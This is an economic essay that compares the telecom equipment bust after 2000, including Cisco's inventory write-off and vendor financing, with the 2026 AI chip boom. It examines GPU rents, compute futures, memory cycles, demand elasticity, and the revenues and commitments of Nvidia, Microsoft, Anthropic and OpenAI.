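Around the peak of the boom, Lucent had agreed to provide about $8 billion in customer financing, Nortel about $3 billion and Cisco about $2.4 billion. Customers had drawn only part of this money when the market turned, but Lucent still set aside roughly $3.5 billion in its 2001 and 2002 financial years for bad debts and customer loans. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless carrier that filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

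Cisco's losses were smaller. Its allowance for customers who might not pay rose from $43 million in July 2000 to $288 million a year later, according to its annual report. Cisco also deducted $3.0 billion from its sales that year, up from $1.4 billion, for items that included reserves for leases and loans to customers.

The amounts involved don't really support the leading role that accounts of the bust often give vendor financing. The three companies' commitments came to less than $14 billion, while American carriers invested $121 billion in 2000 alone. Most of the money came from bond investors, banks and shareholders. But vendor financing did make the suppliers' sales look healthier than they were, and it tied the suppliers to the customers most likely to fail.

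### Cisco, before and after

Cisco made most of the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the most valuable company in the world. Its fiscal 2001 ran from August 2000 to late July 2001.

| Fiscal year | Sales ($bn) | Change | Net profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 12.2 | +43% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 18.9 | +55% | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 22.3 | +18% | −1.0 |
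| 2002 | 18.9 | −15% | 1.9 |
| 2003 | 18.9 | 0% | 3.6 |

The crash doesn't show in the yearly figures because fiscal 2001 includes both the best quarter of the boom and the worst quarter of the bust. The quarterly sales come from CNNMoney's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001) and from results that Cisco (2001), Cisco and Cisco (2002) announced at the time.

| Quarter ending | Sales ($bn) |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | 4.9 |
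| July 2000 | 5.7 |
| October 2000 | 6.5 |
| January 2001 | 6.7 |
| April 2001 | 4.7 |
| July 2001 | 4.3 |
| October 2001 | 4.4 |
| January 2002 | 4.8 |

Cisco's shares reached their highest close, just over $80, on 27 March 2000. By the end of that year they had fallen by about half, to around $38, even though sales were still setting records. Profit for the six months to January 2001 was $1.67 billion, 36% more than a year earlier, according to Cisco's filing for the period. In one hint of trouble, the filing also showed that the company had set aside more than twice as much as before for inventory it might not sell.

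Sales then fell by about 30% in a single quarter. Cisco had run short of components during the boom, so it had stocked up on parts with long delivery times and promised suppliers that it would buy more. When orders suddenly dropped, it owned or had agreed to buy far more than it could use. It took a charge of $2.25 billion for the excess in the quarter to April 2001. (The next quarter it recovered $187 million of this, mainly because settling with suppliers had cost less than it expected. CNNMoney reported the $187 million as a further charge.)

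The charge caused much of the fall in Cisco's gross margin on products, from 64.9% in fiscal 2000 to 47.9% in fiscal 2001. Without it, the margin would still have fallen to about 58% because of lower volumes, higher costs and price competition. Cisco announced that it would cut about 6,000 regular jobs. But it was never close to bankruptcy. Its operations generated $6.4 billion in cash in fiscal 2001, and it ended the year with $18.5 billion in cash and investments.

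Cisco's shares kept falling long after its sales had steadied. Cisco (2002) reported sales of $4.8 billion for the quarter to April 2002, the same as in the quarter before and slightly more than a year earlier. In October 2002 the shares closed at $8.60, down 89% from their peak.

Cisco sold almost exactly as much in fiscal 2002 as in fiscal 2000, so sales alone can't explain a fall of that size. Investors valued those sales far less by then. At the peak, the company was worth about 30 times its yearly sales and about 150 times its yearly profit, even by its preferred measure of profit, which left out acquisition costs. In October 2002 it was worth little more than three times its yearly sales.

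Cisco's shares did not close above their March 2000 peak until December 2025. By then its yearly sales had tripled. The company had paid dividends since 2011, but after inflation its share price was still only about half its 2000 peak.

### Optical parts, chips and the timing of the fall

Companies further up the supply chain suffered more than Cisco. Sales at JDS Uniphase, a leading maker of the lasers and other parts inside optical equipment, fell from $3.2 billion in fiscal 2001 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2002. The company also reported a loss of about $56 billion for fiscal 2001, then the largest in American corporate history. Most of that loss involved no cash. It came from sharply reducing the recorded value of rivals the company had bought with its own highly priced shares.

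World chip sales rose by more than a third in 2000, to about $204 billion. They fell 32% in 2001, to $139 billion, the worst yearly fall on record, and did not pass the 2000 level until 2004. The telecom bust was only one cause of the fall. American businesses cut their spending on computers by 23% in 2001, a slightly larger cut than they made to communications equipment, and the price of memory chips collapsed.

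Sales and investment turned well after share prices did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2000 | The SOX and Cisco's shares peak |
| Mid-2000 | American business investment starts to decline |
| Autumn 2000 | World chip sales peak |
| Quarter to January 2001 | Cisco's sales peak |
| April 2001 | Cisco announces job cuts and Winstar fails |
| January 2002 | Global Crossing fails |
| July 2002 | WorldCom fails |
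| October 2002 | The SOX and Cisco's shares reach their lows |

The date for business investment comes from *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, a study of the boom and the bust by McCarthy (2004) of the New York Federal Reserve. Investment by communications companies at first moved in the opposite direction, with an unsustainable surge in 2000 that McCarthy attributes to overly optimistic profit forecasts.

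The industry's mood also lagged behind share prices. Hecht recalls in *OSA Centennial Snapshots* that nearly 38,000 people, a record, attended the main optical-fibre conference in 2001. The exhibitors' share prices had peaked about a year earlier.

For more than six months, an investor who looked only at chip sales would have seen the share price fall while business boomed, and might have concluded that the shares were a bargain. Shortages lengthen this lag between share prices and sales. When parts are scarce, customers order early and suppliers work through a backlog, so shipments can keep rising after new orders have weakened. But share prices also often fall when no downturn follows, so strong current sales in 2000 could not show whether one was coming.

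### What survived

Internet traffic roughly doubled again in 2001, during the bust. Total revenue from telecom services was still rising, and Odlyzko saw no crash in those services as a whole. Long-distance carriers were losing voice revenue, but mobile services were booming. The collapse was among suppliers that had expected the demand from a burst of construction to last.

Equipment makers waited much longer for a recovery than internet users did. In July 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko expected that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. Business spending on communications equipment rose 15% in 2003, after falls of 21% and 10% in the previous two years, but remained well below its 2000 level.

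Cheap bandwidth helped the companies that used it. Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) predicted that backbone transport would remain a commodity with low revenues, and that profit opportunities would move to the edges of the network. Google, which bought dark fibre in the mid-2000s, and later video services fit that prediction well. Few investors who had paid for the networks shared in those profits.

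Much of the fibre from around 2000 was probably never used, because better fibre came on the market before the older fibre was needed. The empty conduits beside it stayed useful for longer, and at least some carriers later pulled newer fibre through them without having to dig again. The popular story that the boom's dark fibre eventually carried the modern internet is therefore only partly right.

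## Is computing power a commodity whose sellers' profits will fall?

If computing power is a commodity, the high profits of chip makers in 2026 should attract rivals until competition removes most of those profits. Buyers of a commodity can swap one seller's units for another's, so sellers have to compete on price. New supply then pushes margins down until a typical producer earns only its cost of capital, the return investors require to put money into a business. Something much like this happened to long-distance bandwidth after 2000.

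By this argument, chip profits can collapse even if AI succeeds and the world uses more computing than ever. A company that runs AI models wants the most computing per dollar spent on chips, electricity and buildings, so high chip prices give it a reason to try cheaper chips or design its own. Shortages also lead chip makers to build factories, which take years to finish and tend to open at around the same time. Once a factory exists, its owner will keep it running at any price that covers wages, materials and power, even if that price never recovers the cost of construction.

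In the spring of 2026, the anonymous newsletter writer kakashiii111 (2026) argued in *Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components* that "GPUs are not in short supply". The writer claimed that only the chips already running in finished data centres were scarce and that hundreds of thousands more sat in storage waiting for buildings and power, but gave no source for that number. The writer expected large write-offs and steep falls in the prices of processors and memory. The chip-industry analysts at TechInsights also told readers to "prepare for the reversal" in *The Chip Insider®– Risk of an AI Bubble*, but their reason was how fast AI had grown.

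Wang and Chen attribute part of the chip leaders' profits to "bottleneck rents", the extra money a seller earns by controlling a scarce step in production. These profits last as long as that step remains scarce and under the seller's control.

### How much of the profit depends on price

A chip maker with $100 of revenue and a gross margin of 75% spends $25 making its chips. If overheads such as research and administration cost another $10, its profit is $65.

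| | Start | Price halves | Price halves, volume doubles | Price halves, volume triples | Price and unit cost halve, volume doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Direct costs | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Overheads | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit | 65 | 15 | 40 | 65 | 65 |

When the price halves, profit falls by 77%. Doubling the number of chips sold restores revenue but not profit, because each chip now earns $25 above its direct cost instead of $75. The company has to sell three times as many chips as before to return to its original profit of $65.

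The last column is different because the price fell along with the cost of making each chip. Technical progress has lowered both for decades. A price cut forced by a rival doesn't lower that cost, so it reduces profits far more.

Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to January 2026. Broadcom's was about 68% in its 2025 financial year, or roughly 78% excluding the cost of past acquisitions. Both Broadcom figures include its large software business. Micron's gross margin was about 45% in the summer of 2025. Its quarterly revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, mostly because memory prices soared. Even if its direct costs doubled in that time, its gross margin would have risen to about 77%.

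Margins this high can fall quickly. Nvidia's dropped from 65% to 57% in the year to January 2023, when sales of its gaming chips slumped. Intel's fell from 62% in 2018 to 33% in 2024, even though companies had spent decades writing software for its processors.

### Is one hour on a GPU as good as another?

Most public prices for computing power are for renting the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) found prices from $1.38 an hour at small providers to $12.29 at hyperscalers for functionally the same chip. If an hour on an H100 were a commodity, it would cost about the same everywhere.

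Part of that range exists only in list prices, because large customers negotiate discounts with hyperscalers. The rest reflects differences between sellers, such as reliability, fast connections between chips, and having thousands of chips in one building.

Different chips suit different jobs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that some large models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, which wire 72 GPUs together, while older H100s can still be the best value for training. But when new chips ran out in early 2026, customers took old ones, and kakashiii111 noted that even the A100, launched in 2020, was popular again. So GPUs can replace one another to a degree, at different prices, as grades of crude oil do.

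### What happened to rents

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the following H100 rents in dollars per hour. The composite index combines posted prices with contract surveys and gives hyperscalers the most weight. The ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
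| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The fall in H100 rents up to October 2025 is consistent with a commodity glut, but older chips also lose value when newer ones do the same work for less money. Nvidia's gross margin stayed above 70% in each financial year while H100 rents were falling. Lower rents hurt H100 owners well before they hurt Nvidia.

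One-year rents then rose by nearly 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise to demand from AI agents and image and video generation, and to memory costs that led some operators to delay new servers. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. The composite index showed none of this increase. Providers that rent by the hour tend to sell out rather than change their posted prices, so those prices can stay flat through a severe shortage.

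Rents had split by the autumn. The median posted price for the newest generation of GPUs was $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The generation that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. (The list of providers and chips changes from month to month, so these medians partly compare different things.)

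Signs of a glut appeared in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who suspected that startups had committed to too much capacity. SpaceX, which rents out large AI data centres, cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Parekh added that Anthropic had handed back chips and that curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips might free up more.

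These reports seem to conflict with *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), which found that GPU rents were up for the year. Both can be right, since rents could fall for a few weeks and still end the year higher. A few weeks of lower rents are also not enough evidence of a lasting glut.

Long contracts are better evidence of what buyers and sellers expect. Jensen Huang said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and can bring in $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, checked this against company disclosures:

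| Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million |
| Building cost, spread over five years | $8.6 million to $11.4 million |

If the first year of the best-paid five-year contract is worth the short-term price of $40 million, the other four years average only about $13 million. This calculation overstates the expected fall in price, because short-term customers pay extra for the freedom to leave, and some of the long contracts may date from before the shortage. Still, the cheapest five-year contract brings in about what the building costs, before electricity and interest. Buyers and sellers were pricing computing much closer to its cost in five-year contracts than in five-month ones.

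### Futures on computing power

Commodities such as oil have public prices, and exchanges want to create one for computing. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 rental index in May 2025. As of August 2026, CME Group planned to list futures on rents for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, from 5 October (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). A data-centre owner could use these contracts to lock in future rents. Two competitors, ICE and Architect, were preparing contracts based on other benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*).

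That month the CFTC, the American futures regulator, asked for comments on contracts tied to the price of access to computing power. Its chairman, Michael Selig, called computing "the commodity that will power the intelligence economy", according to Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026). American futures law uses "commodity" for almost anything a futures contract can refer to, so Selig's phrase doesn't settle whether sellers' profits will fall. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, reports that the regulator expressed more doubt in its request. It was concerned that buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private, and that computing may not yet be standardized or interchangeable enough for such contracts.

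Campbell reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would miss its October date for lack of approval, and it did. In November the regulator extended its review by at least 60 days, which pushed any launch into 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), a Chinese report citing the Financial Times. The regulator worried that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate the price. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already objected that the prediction market Kalshi offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026).

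### Who can switch away from Nvidia?

Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another chip means rewriting and retuning that software. For a small company, this work usually costs more than a cheaper chip would save. A hyperscaler that spends $20 billion a year on chips at a 75% gross margin pays $15 billion more than the chips cost to make. If designing its own chips cut its bill by even a fifth, it would save $4 billion a year, enough to pay many engineers.

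The customers who buy the most chips are also best able to switch to other chips. Google has designed AI chips, called TPUs, for over a decade and trains its Gemini models on them. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs. By then Amazon had installed nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, which also uses Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has a chip called Jalapeño, and The Information reported that the company was in talks to install it in an outside data centre. The research firm TrendForce projected that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

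Custom chips take sales from Nvidia but not necessarily from the chip sector. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom. In November, Broadcom's shares barely fell, while Nvidia's shares lost a quarter of their value. That fits a shift towards custom chips, although Nvidia had other troubles that month.

AMD sells to anyone and competes more directly with Nvidia. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips, and AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if both sides met certain targets. That amounts to a large discount paid in shares. But AMD's chips are not always cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. IntuitionLabs puts the cheapest on-demand MI300X, an AMD chip with much more memory than Nvidia's H100, at $2.59 an hour, well above the cheapest H100.

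Huawei, Nvidia's main rival in China, sells a line of AI chips called Ascend and plans to release a new generation each year from 2026. It can replace Nvidia in many Chinese data centres. But American export controls keep its manufacturers from buying the most advanced chip-making machines, so Huawei does little to lower prices elsewhere.

Rich companies can start designing AI chips fairly easily, but it is almost impossible for a new company to start manufacturing them. Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia all depend on TSMC's most advanced factories and on the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When those factories are full, a new chip design mostly takes capacity from other designs and adds little to total supply. Competition can then lower Nvidia's margin while TSMC and the memory makers charge more.

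### Memory already behaves like a commodity

Ordinary DRAM follows common technical standards, so a computer maker can replace Micron's chips with Samsung's, and research firms publish the going price. TrendForce's contract price for a standard 8-gigabit chip fell 66%, from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 in December 2019. It rose to $4.10 in the summer of 2021, then fell 68% to $1.30 by the autumn of 2023.

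Micron's accounts show what those swings did to profits. Its financial year ends around the start of September.

| Financial year | Revenue ($bn) | Gross margin | Net profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20.3 | 42% | 5.1 |
| 2018 | 30.4 | 59% | 14.1 |
| 2019 | 23.4 | 46% | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 21.4 | 31% | 2.7 |
| 2021 | 27.7 | 38% | 5.9 |
| 2022 | 30.8 | 45% | 8.7 |
| 2023 | 15.5 | −9% | −5.8 |
| 2024 | 25.1 | 22% | 0.8 |
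| 2025 | 37.4 | 40% | 8.5 |

The memory downturns of 2019 and 2023 followed the same course. Customers built up stocks during a shortage. They still needed memory afterwards, but they stopped ordering and used what they had, just as new capacity arrived.

Micron's share price fell before its profits did. It dropped by about half between late May and late December 2018, although the company's best quarter ended that August. Investors who bought at the May peak paid less than six times that year's record profit, but the low P/E did not protect them.

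The 2026 shortage is much larger than the earlier ones. SemiAnalysis estimated that first-quarter contract prices for DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, would reach about five times their level a year earlier. HBM makes the shortage worse because it uses roughly three times as much silicon wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM. It is also less of a commodity, since makers must get each version approved for a particular AI chip and often sell it on long contracts.

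Expensive memory also lowers the margins of the companies that buy it. IntuitionLabs reports that HBM now makes up 30% to 40% of the cost of building an AI chip, up from under 20% two generations earlier. In the example above, memory would account for about $9 of the $25 direct cost. If its price doubled and the chip maker couldn't pass the increase on, gross margin would fall from 75% to 66%.

Much of the new supply is due in 2027 and 2028. Under plans announced by early 2026, Micron's first new Idaho factory should start producing in mid-2027, SK Hynix's first factory at Yongin should open that year, and Samsung's next plant at Pyeongtaek should follow in 2028. Delays are common, but if the reversion case is right, profits should start to fall around then.

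### Will chip makers hold back?

In Janus Henderson's *Guardians of the AI galaxy* (2026), fund manager Richard Clode argues that chipmakers have learned restraint. There were 18 DRAM suppliers in 2000 and there are only three major ones today, and TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge processors. A few companies can avoid overbuilding more easily than many can. They also remember the 2023 downturn, and by January 2026 they were only beginning to decide how much capacity to build for AI. A new factory takes about three years to build, so supply is fairly predictable through 2028. Meeting AI companies' forecasts would take three to five times the existing leading-edge capacity.

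Clode also attributes the glut after 2000 partly to chip makers' move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre silicon wafers. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each new factory added far more chips than an old one. No larger size is planned today, so this cause can't recur soon.

The memory record is hard to square with the claim about restraint. DRAM already had only three major suppliers when prices fell by two thirds in 2018–2019, and again in 2021–2023. Having few sellers did not prevent either bust. A company that holds back while its two rivals expand loses market share for years, and painful memories of 2023 may fade quickly when gross margins pass 70%. (Janus Henderson also invests in technology shares, so it has an interest in the answer.)

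The argument is stronger for TSMC and ASML. No other company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines like ASML's, and no company matches TSMC at making advanced processors, so their customers can't switch to a cheaper supplier. But TSMC's limited capacity protects its own profits first, and Nvidia's only while Nvidia holds most of that capacity. Nvidia has tried to secure it by booking far ahead, and kakashiii111 cites over $100 billion of supply commitments in Nvidia's annual report. Those bookings keep rivals short of chips while demand is strong, but they would become a burden if demand weakened, as Cisco's commitments to its suppliers did in 2001.

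Nvidia also protects its profits by selling complete systems. Its racks combine GPUs with the networking and software to run them as one machine, so a rival has to match more than a chip. This raises the cost of switching for most buyers, but Google and Amazon already build whole systems of their own.

### Would cheaper computing raise total spending?

Optimists also reply that if computing gets cheaper, people will use so much more of it that spending will rise. They call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

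Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If ε stays constant, then

$$\text{volume} \propto P^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{revenue} = P \times \text{volume} \propto P^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

A fall in the price *P* raises revenue only if the elasticity ε is above 1. If unit costs don't fall, sellers need a higher elasticity to maintain their profits. In the example, volume has to triple when the price halves, which requires an elasticity of ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If unit costs halve too, an elasticity of 1 is enough.

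The requirement is even stricter for chips, because they are only part of the cost of computing. Suppose chips account for 60% of that cost, and buildings, power and other expenses make up the rest. Halving the chip price then makes computing only 30% cheaper, so demand for computing would need an elasticity of about 3.1 for chip volume to triple.

Nvidia's gross margin of 75% is also a clue to how strongly demand responds to price. At that margin, a small price cut raises profit if the price elasticity of demand for its chips is above 1.33. If buyers were that responsive, Nvidia would have had good reason to cut prices already. Perhaps they aren't, or perhaps Nvidia couldn't get enough extra chips made to serve them. The second explanation was plausible during the shortage but would not hold in a glut.

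Token prices offer a rough test. A token is a short piece of text, and AI developers charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026 while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose 8%, compared with 40% the month before.

If the lower price caused all of the increase in use, those figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2. But use was already growing quickly, so the lower price didn't cause all of it. If use would have grown by more than about 9% that month without a price cut, the elasticity was below 1. For the elasticity to be 1.6, use would have had to fall by 18% without the cut. One month is a short test, though, because companies need time to find new uses for cheaper AI. The average price also falls when customers merely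 switch to cheaper models. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who found that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most.

Optimists also claim both that higher prices will barely reduce the use of computing and that lower prices will greatly increase it. These claims are hard to combine. SemiAnalysis made the first in the spring, arguing that demand was "relatively inelastic (for now)", since AI tools returned five to ten times their cost and customers would pay much higher rents before cutting back. But if use barely falls when prices rise, it may barely rise when they fall, and a glut would then reduce revenue sharply. Both claims can hold only if demand responds much more to price cuts than to price rises, for example because cheap computing opens up uses that nobody would pay for at today's prices.

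World chip sales rose from $204 billion in 2000 to nearly $800 billion in 2025, even as the price of a given amount of computing fell many times over. Most of that price decline came from cheaper production. When costs fall along with prices, sellers need less growth in demand to maintain their profits than they would in a price war. Even so, chip sales fell sharply in 2001, 2019 and 2023.

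## Is the demand for AI chips real, and can chip sales fall even if it is?

Demand for AI computing was real in the autumn of 2026. Cloud companies reported more of it than they could serve, and AI developers' revenue was growing quickly. But chip sales can fall even while people use more computing every year, because cloud companies buy chips mainly to expand. Sales depend on how fast use is growing, so slower growth can be enough to reduce them.

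### The case for real demand

On a podcast during the 2026 rally, Josh Brown raised Cisco's crash as a warning, and Denise Chisholm, a strategist at the investment firm Fidelity, defended chip shares (Phillips, *Strategist Defends Semiconductor Rally Despite Bubble Fears*). She replied that Micron's memory "is put into use immediately", unlike the fibre that carriers left unused in 2000. She added that data centres were "literally saying we're short compute based on today's demand".

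Chip shares had roughly doubled in a year, in line with chip profits. She also calculated that industries that rise 70% to 100% in a year beat the market over the following year about 65% of the time, and she put the odds for chips nearer 70% given their valuation. This is consistent with the finding by Greenwood and colleagues that about half of the largest run-ups end in a crash, because an industry can beat the market for a year and crash in the next. Her figure also leaves out how much the losing industries lost.

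Chisholm thought the cycle in chip sales might be lengthening from about three years to seven, which would delay the next fall but not prevent it.

### Nvidia's results

Nvidia's accounts are the most direct record of what buyers spend on AI chips. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter and $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of the total, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

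Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter was weaker than it looked. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion, up 12%, but that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Sales per week would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion, after growing 20% the quarter before. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to slip from about 75% to 71% or 72%. The forecast allows for an error of 3% either way and assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. Companies often set forecasts that they expect to beat, so this one suggests slower growth but doesn't prove it.

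Nvidia's shares fell that week despite the record sales. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) cites investors' doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could continue at its current pace, though Huang's recent resignation may also have contributed.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products, or 56%. The other $47.5 billion went to smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses, whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year. Those figures put the growth in hyperscalers' purchases at about 71%. Nvidia was therefore becoming less dependent on the hyperscalers, but not necessarily on the few AI developers whose work fills many of these data centres. When news of OpenAI's stalled revenue came out on 4 December, shares in CoreWeave, one of the smaller cloud companies, fell 12%. Ehsan explains that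 AI companies' revenue pays for data-centre budgets, which become orders for processors, memory and equipment.

Nvidia itself has bet on much higher sales, raising its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. At a gross margin of 75%, its direct costs in the October quarter were about $29 billion. If the commitments are all for products it will sell, they equal more than three years of direct costs at that rate. They show how much Nvidia expects to sell, but they aren't orders from customers.

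### Cloud growth and a shortage of computing

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents computing power to AI developers and other companies. Its revenue rose 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion in the quarter to September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, reports that growth was 43% in the previous quarter and that Microsoft expected up to 50% in the next. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that customers still wanted more computing power than the company could supply.

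Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, reported that Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the shortfall arose because some capacity the company was getting from other companies would arrive late, and Microsoft expected to spend over $50 billion in the next quarter. If her explanation is right, the shortfall doesn't show that Microsoft wanted fewer chips.

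Statements about shortages come from companies that want investors to approve of their spending. Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence because the company is a buyer and the shortage cost it money. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing bought under short-term agreements, which came to $5 billion according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). In the filing for its share listing, Anthropic said such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). A company with idle chips would have had no reason to pay that premium.

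### What an order backlog is worth

A backlog is the value of signed contracts that the seller hasn't yet fulfilled. Microsoft's commercial backlog grew 73% in a year to $677 billion. Yet its new commercial orders in the quarter were 12% lower than a year before, partly because one very large Azure order had raised the earlier figure. A backlog grows whenever new orders exceed deliveries, even if those orders are shrinking. New orders are therefore the better early warning of falling demand, although a single very large contract can distort them.

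Cloud contracts also commit customers to pay for computing whether or not they use it. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033, regardless of how much computing it uses. Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers at least $389.9 billion in total, including the Microsoft commitment.

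By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, including on its own data centres. It owes $69.8 billion of this within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Payments after that average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue will have to keep growing to cover them, so part of the cloud companies' backlog depends on that growth.

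A cloud contract also doesn't oblige Microsoft to keep buying chips. Once Microsoft has installed enough to serve the contract, it can collect the payments for years and buy only replacements.

### What AI users pay

Both leading AI developers increased their revenue by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026:

| | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth on previous quarter | Growth in the quarter before that |
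|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Nearly 50% | About 17% |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 47% | 144% |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing. People who knew what OpenAI had told investors first gave its figures to the press, but its finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly confirmed the growth and the $10 billion figure, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals.

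Together they took in 47% more than in the previous quarter, while Nvidia's revenue rose 20% over roughly the same period. On this measure, payments for AI were growing faster than sales of AI chips. But when a business pays Anthropic, some of the money goes to a cloud company, and some of that goes to Nvidia, so the revenues of AI developers, cloud companies and Nvidia shouldn't be added up as three separate signs of demand.

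Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, so it would fall as soon as customers used fewer of them. Growth so far has come from heavier use rather than higher prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, roughly a tenth of what the quarter's growth would otherwise have been.

Friar said OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the quarter and now make up half of its revenue, while consumer sales grew 20%. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying by use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant rose more than 75% in a quarter. Use of AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers, more than doubled when measured in paid credits. Such figures are better evidence of use than subscriptions, which companies can buy and then not use. But Microsoft gave growth rates rather than amounts, and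 growth rates can be high because the starting amounts were small.

Heavy use of AI chips doesn't always bring in enough revenue to cover costs. 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, puts OpenAI's paying users at nearly 100 million, about 8.5% of weekly ChatGPT users. The company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so customers covered less than half of its costs, while Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its costs. OpenAI's demand for chips therefore depends much more than Anthropic's on continued funding from investors.

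### OpenAI's revenue stalls

OpenAI's growth seems to have stopped soon after that quarter. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, its annualized revenue at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. The report also put revenue about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which must therefore have been about $62 billion.

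Annualized revenue is an estimate of what a company would take in over a year at its current pace. According to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI calculates it by adding its revenue from active subscriptions to a projection based on customers' recent use. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

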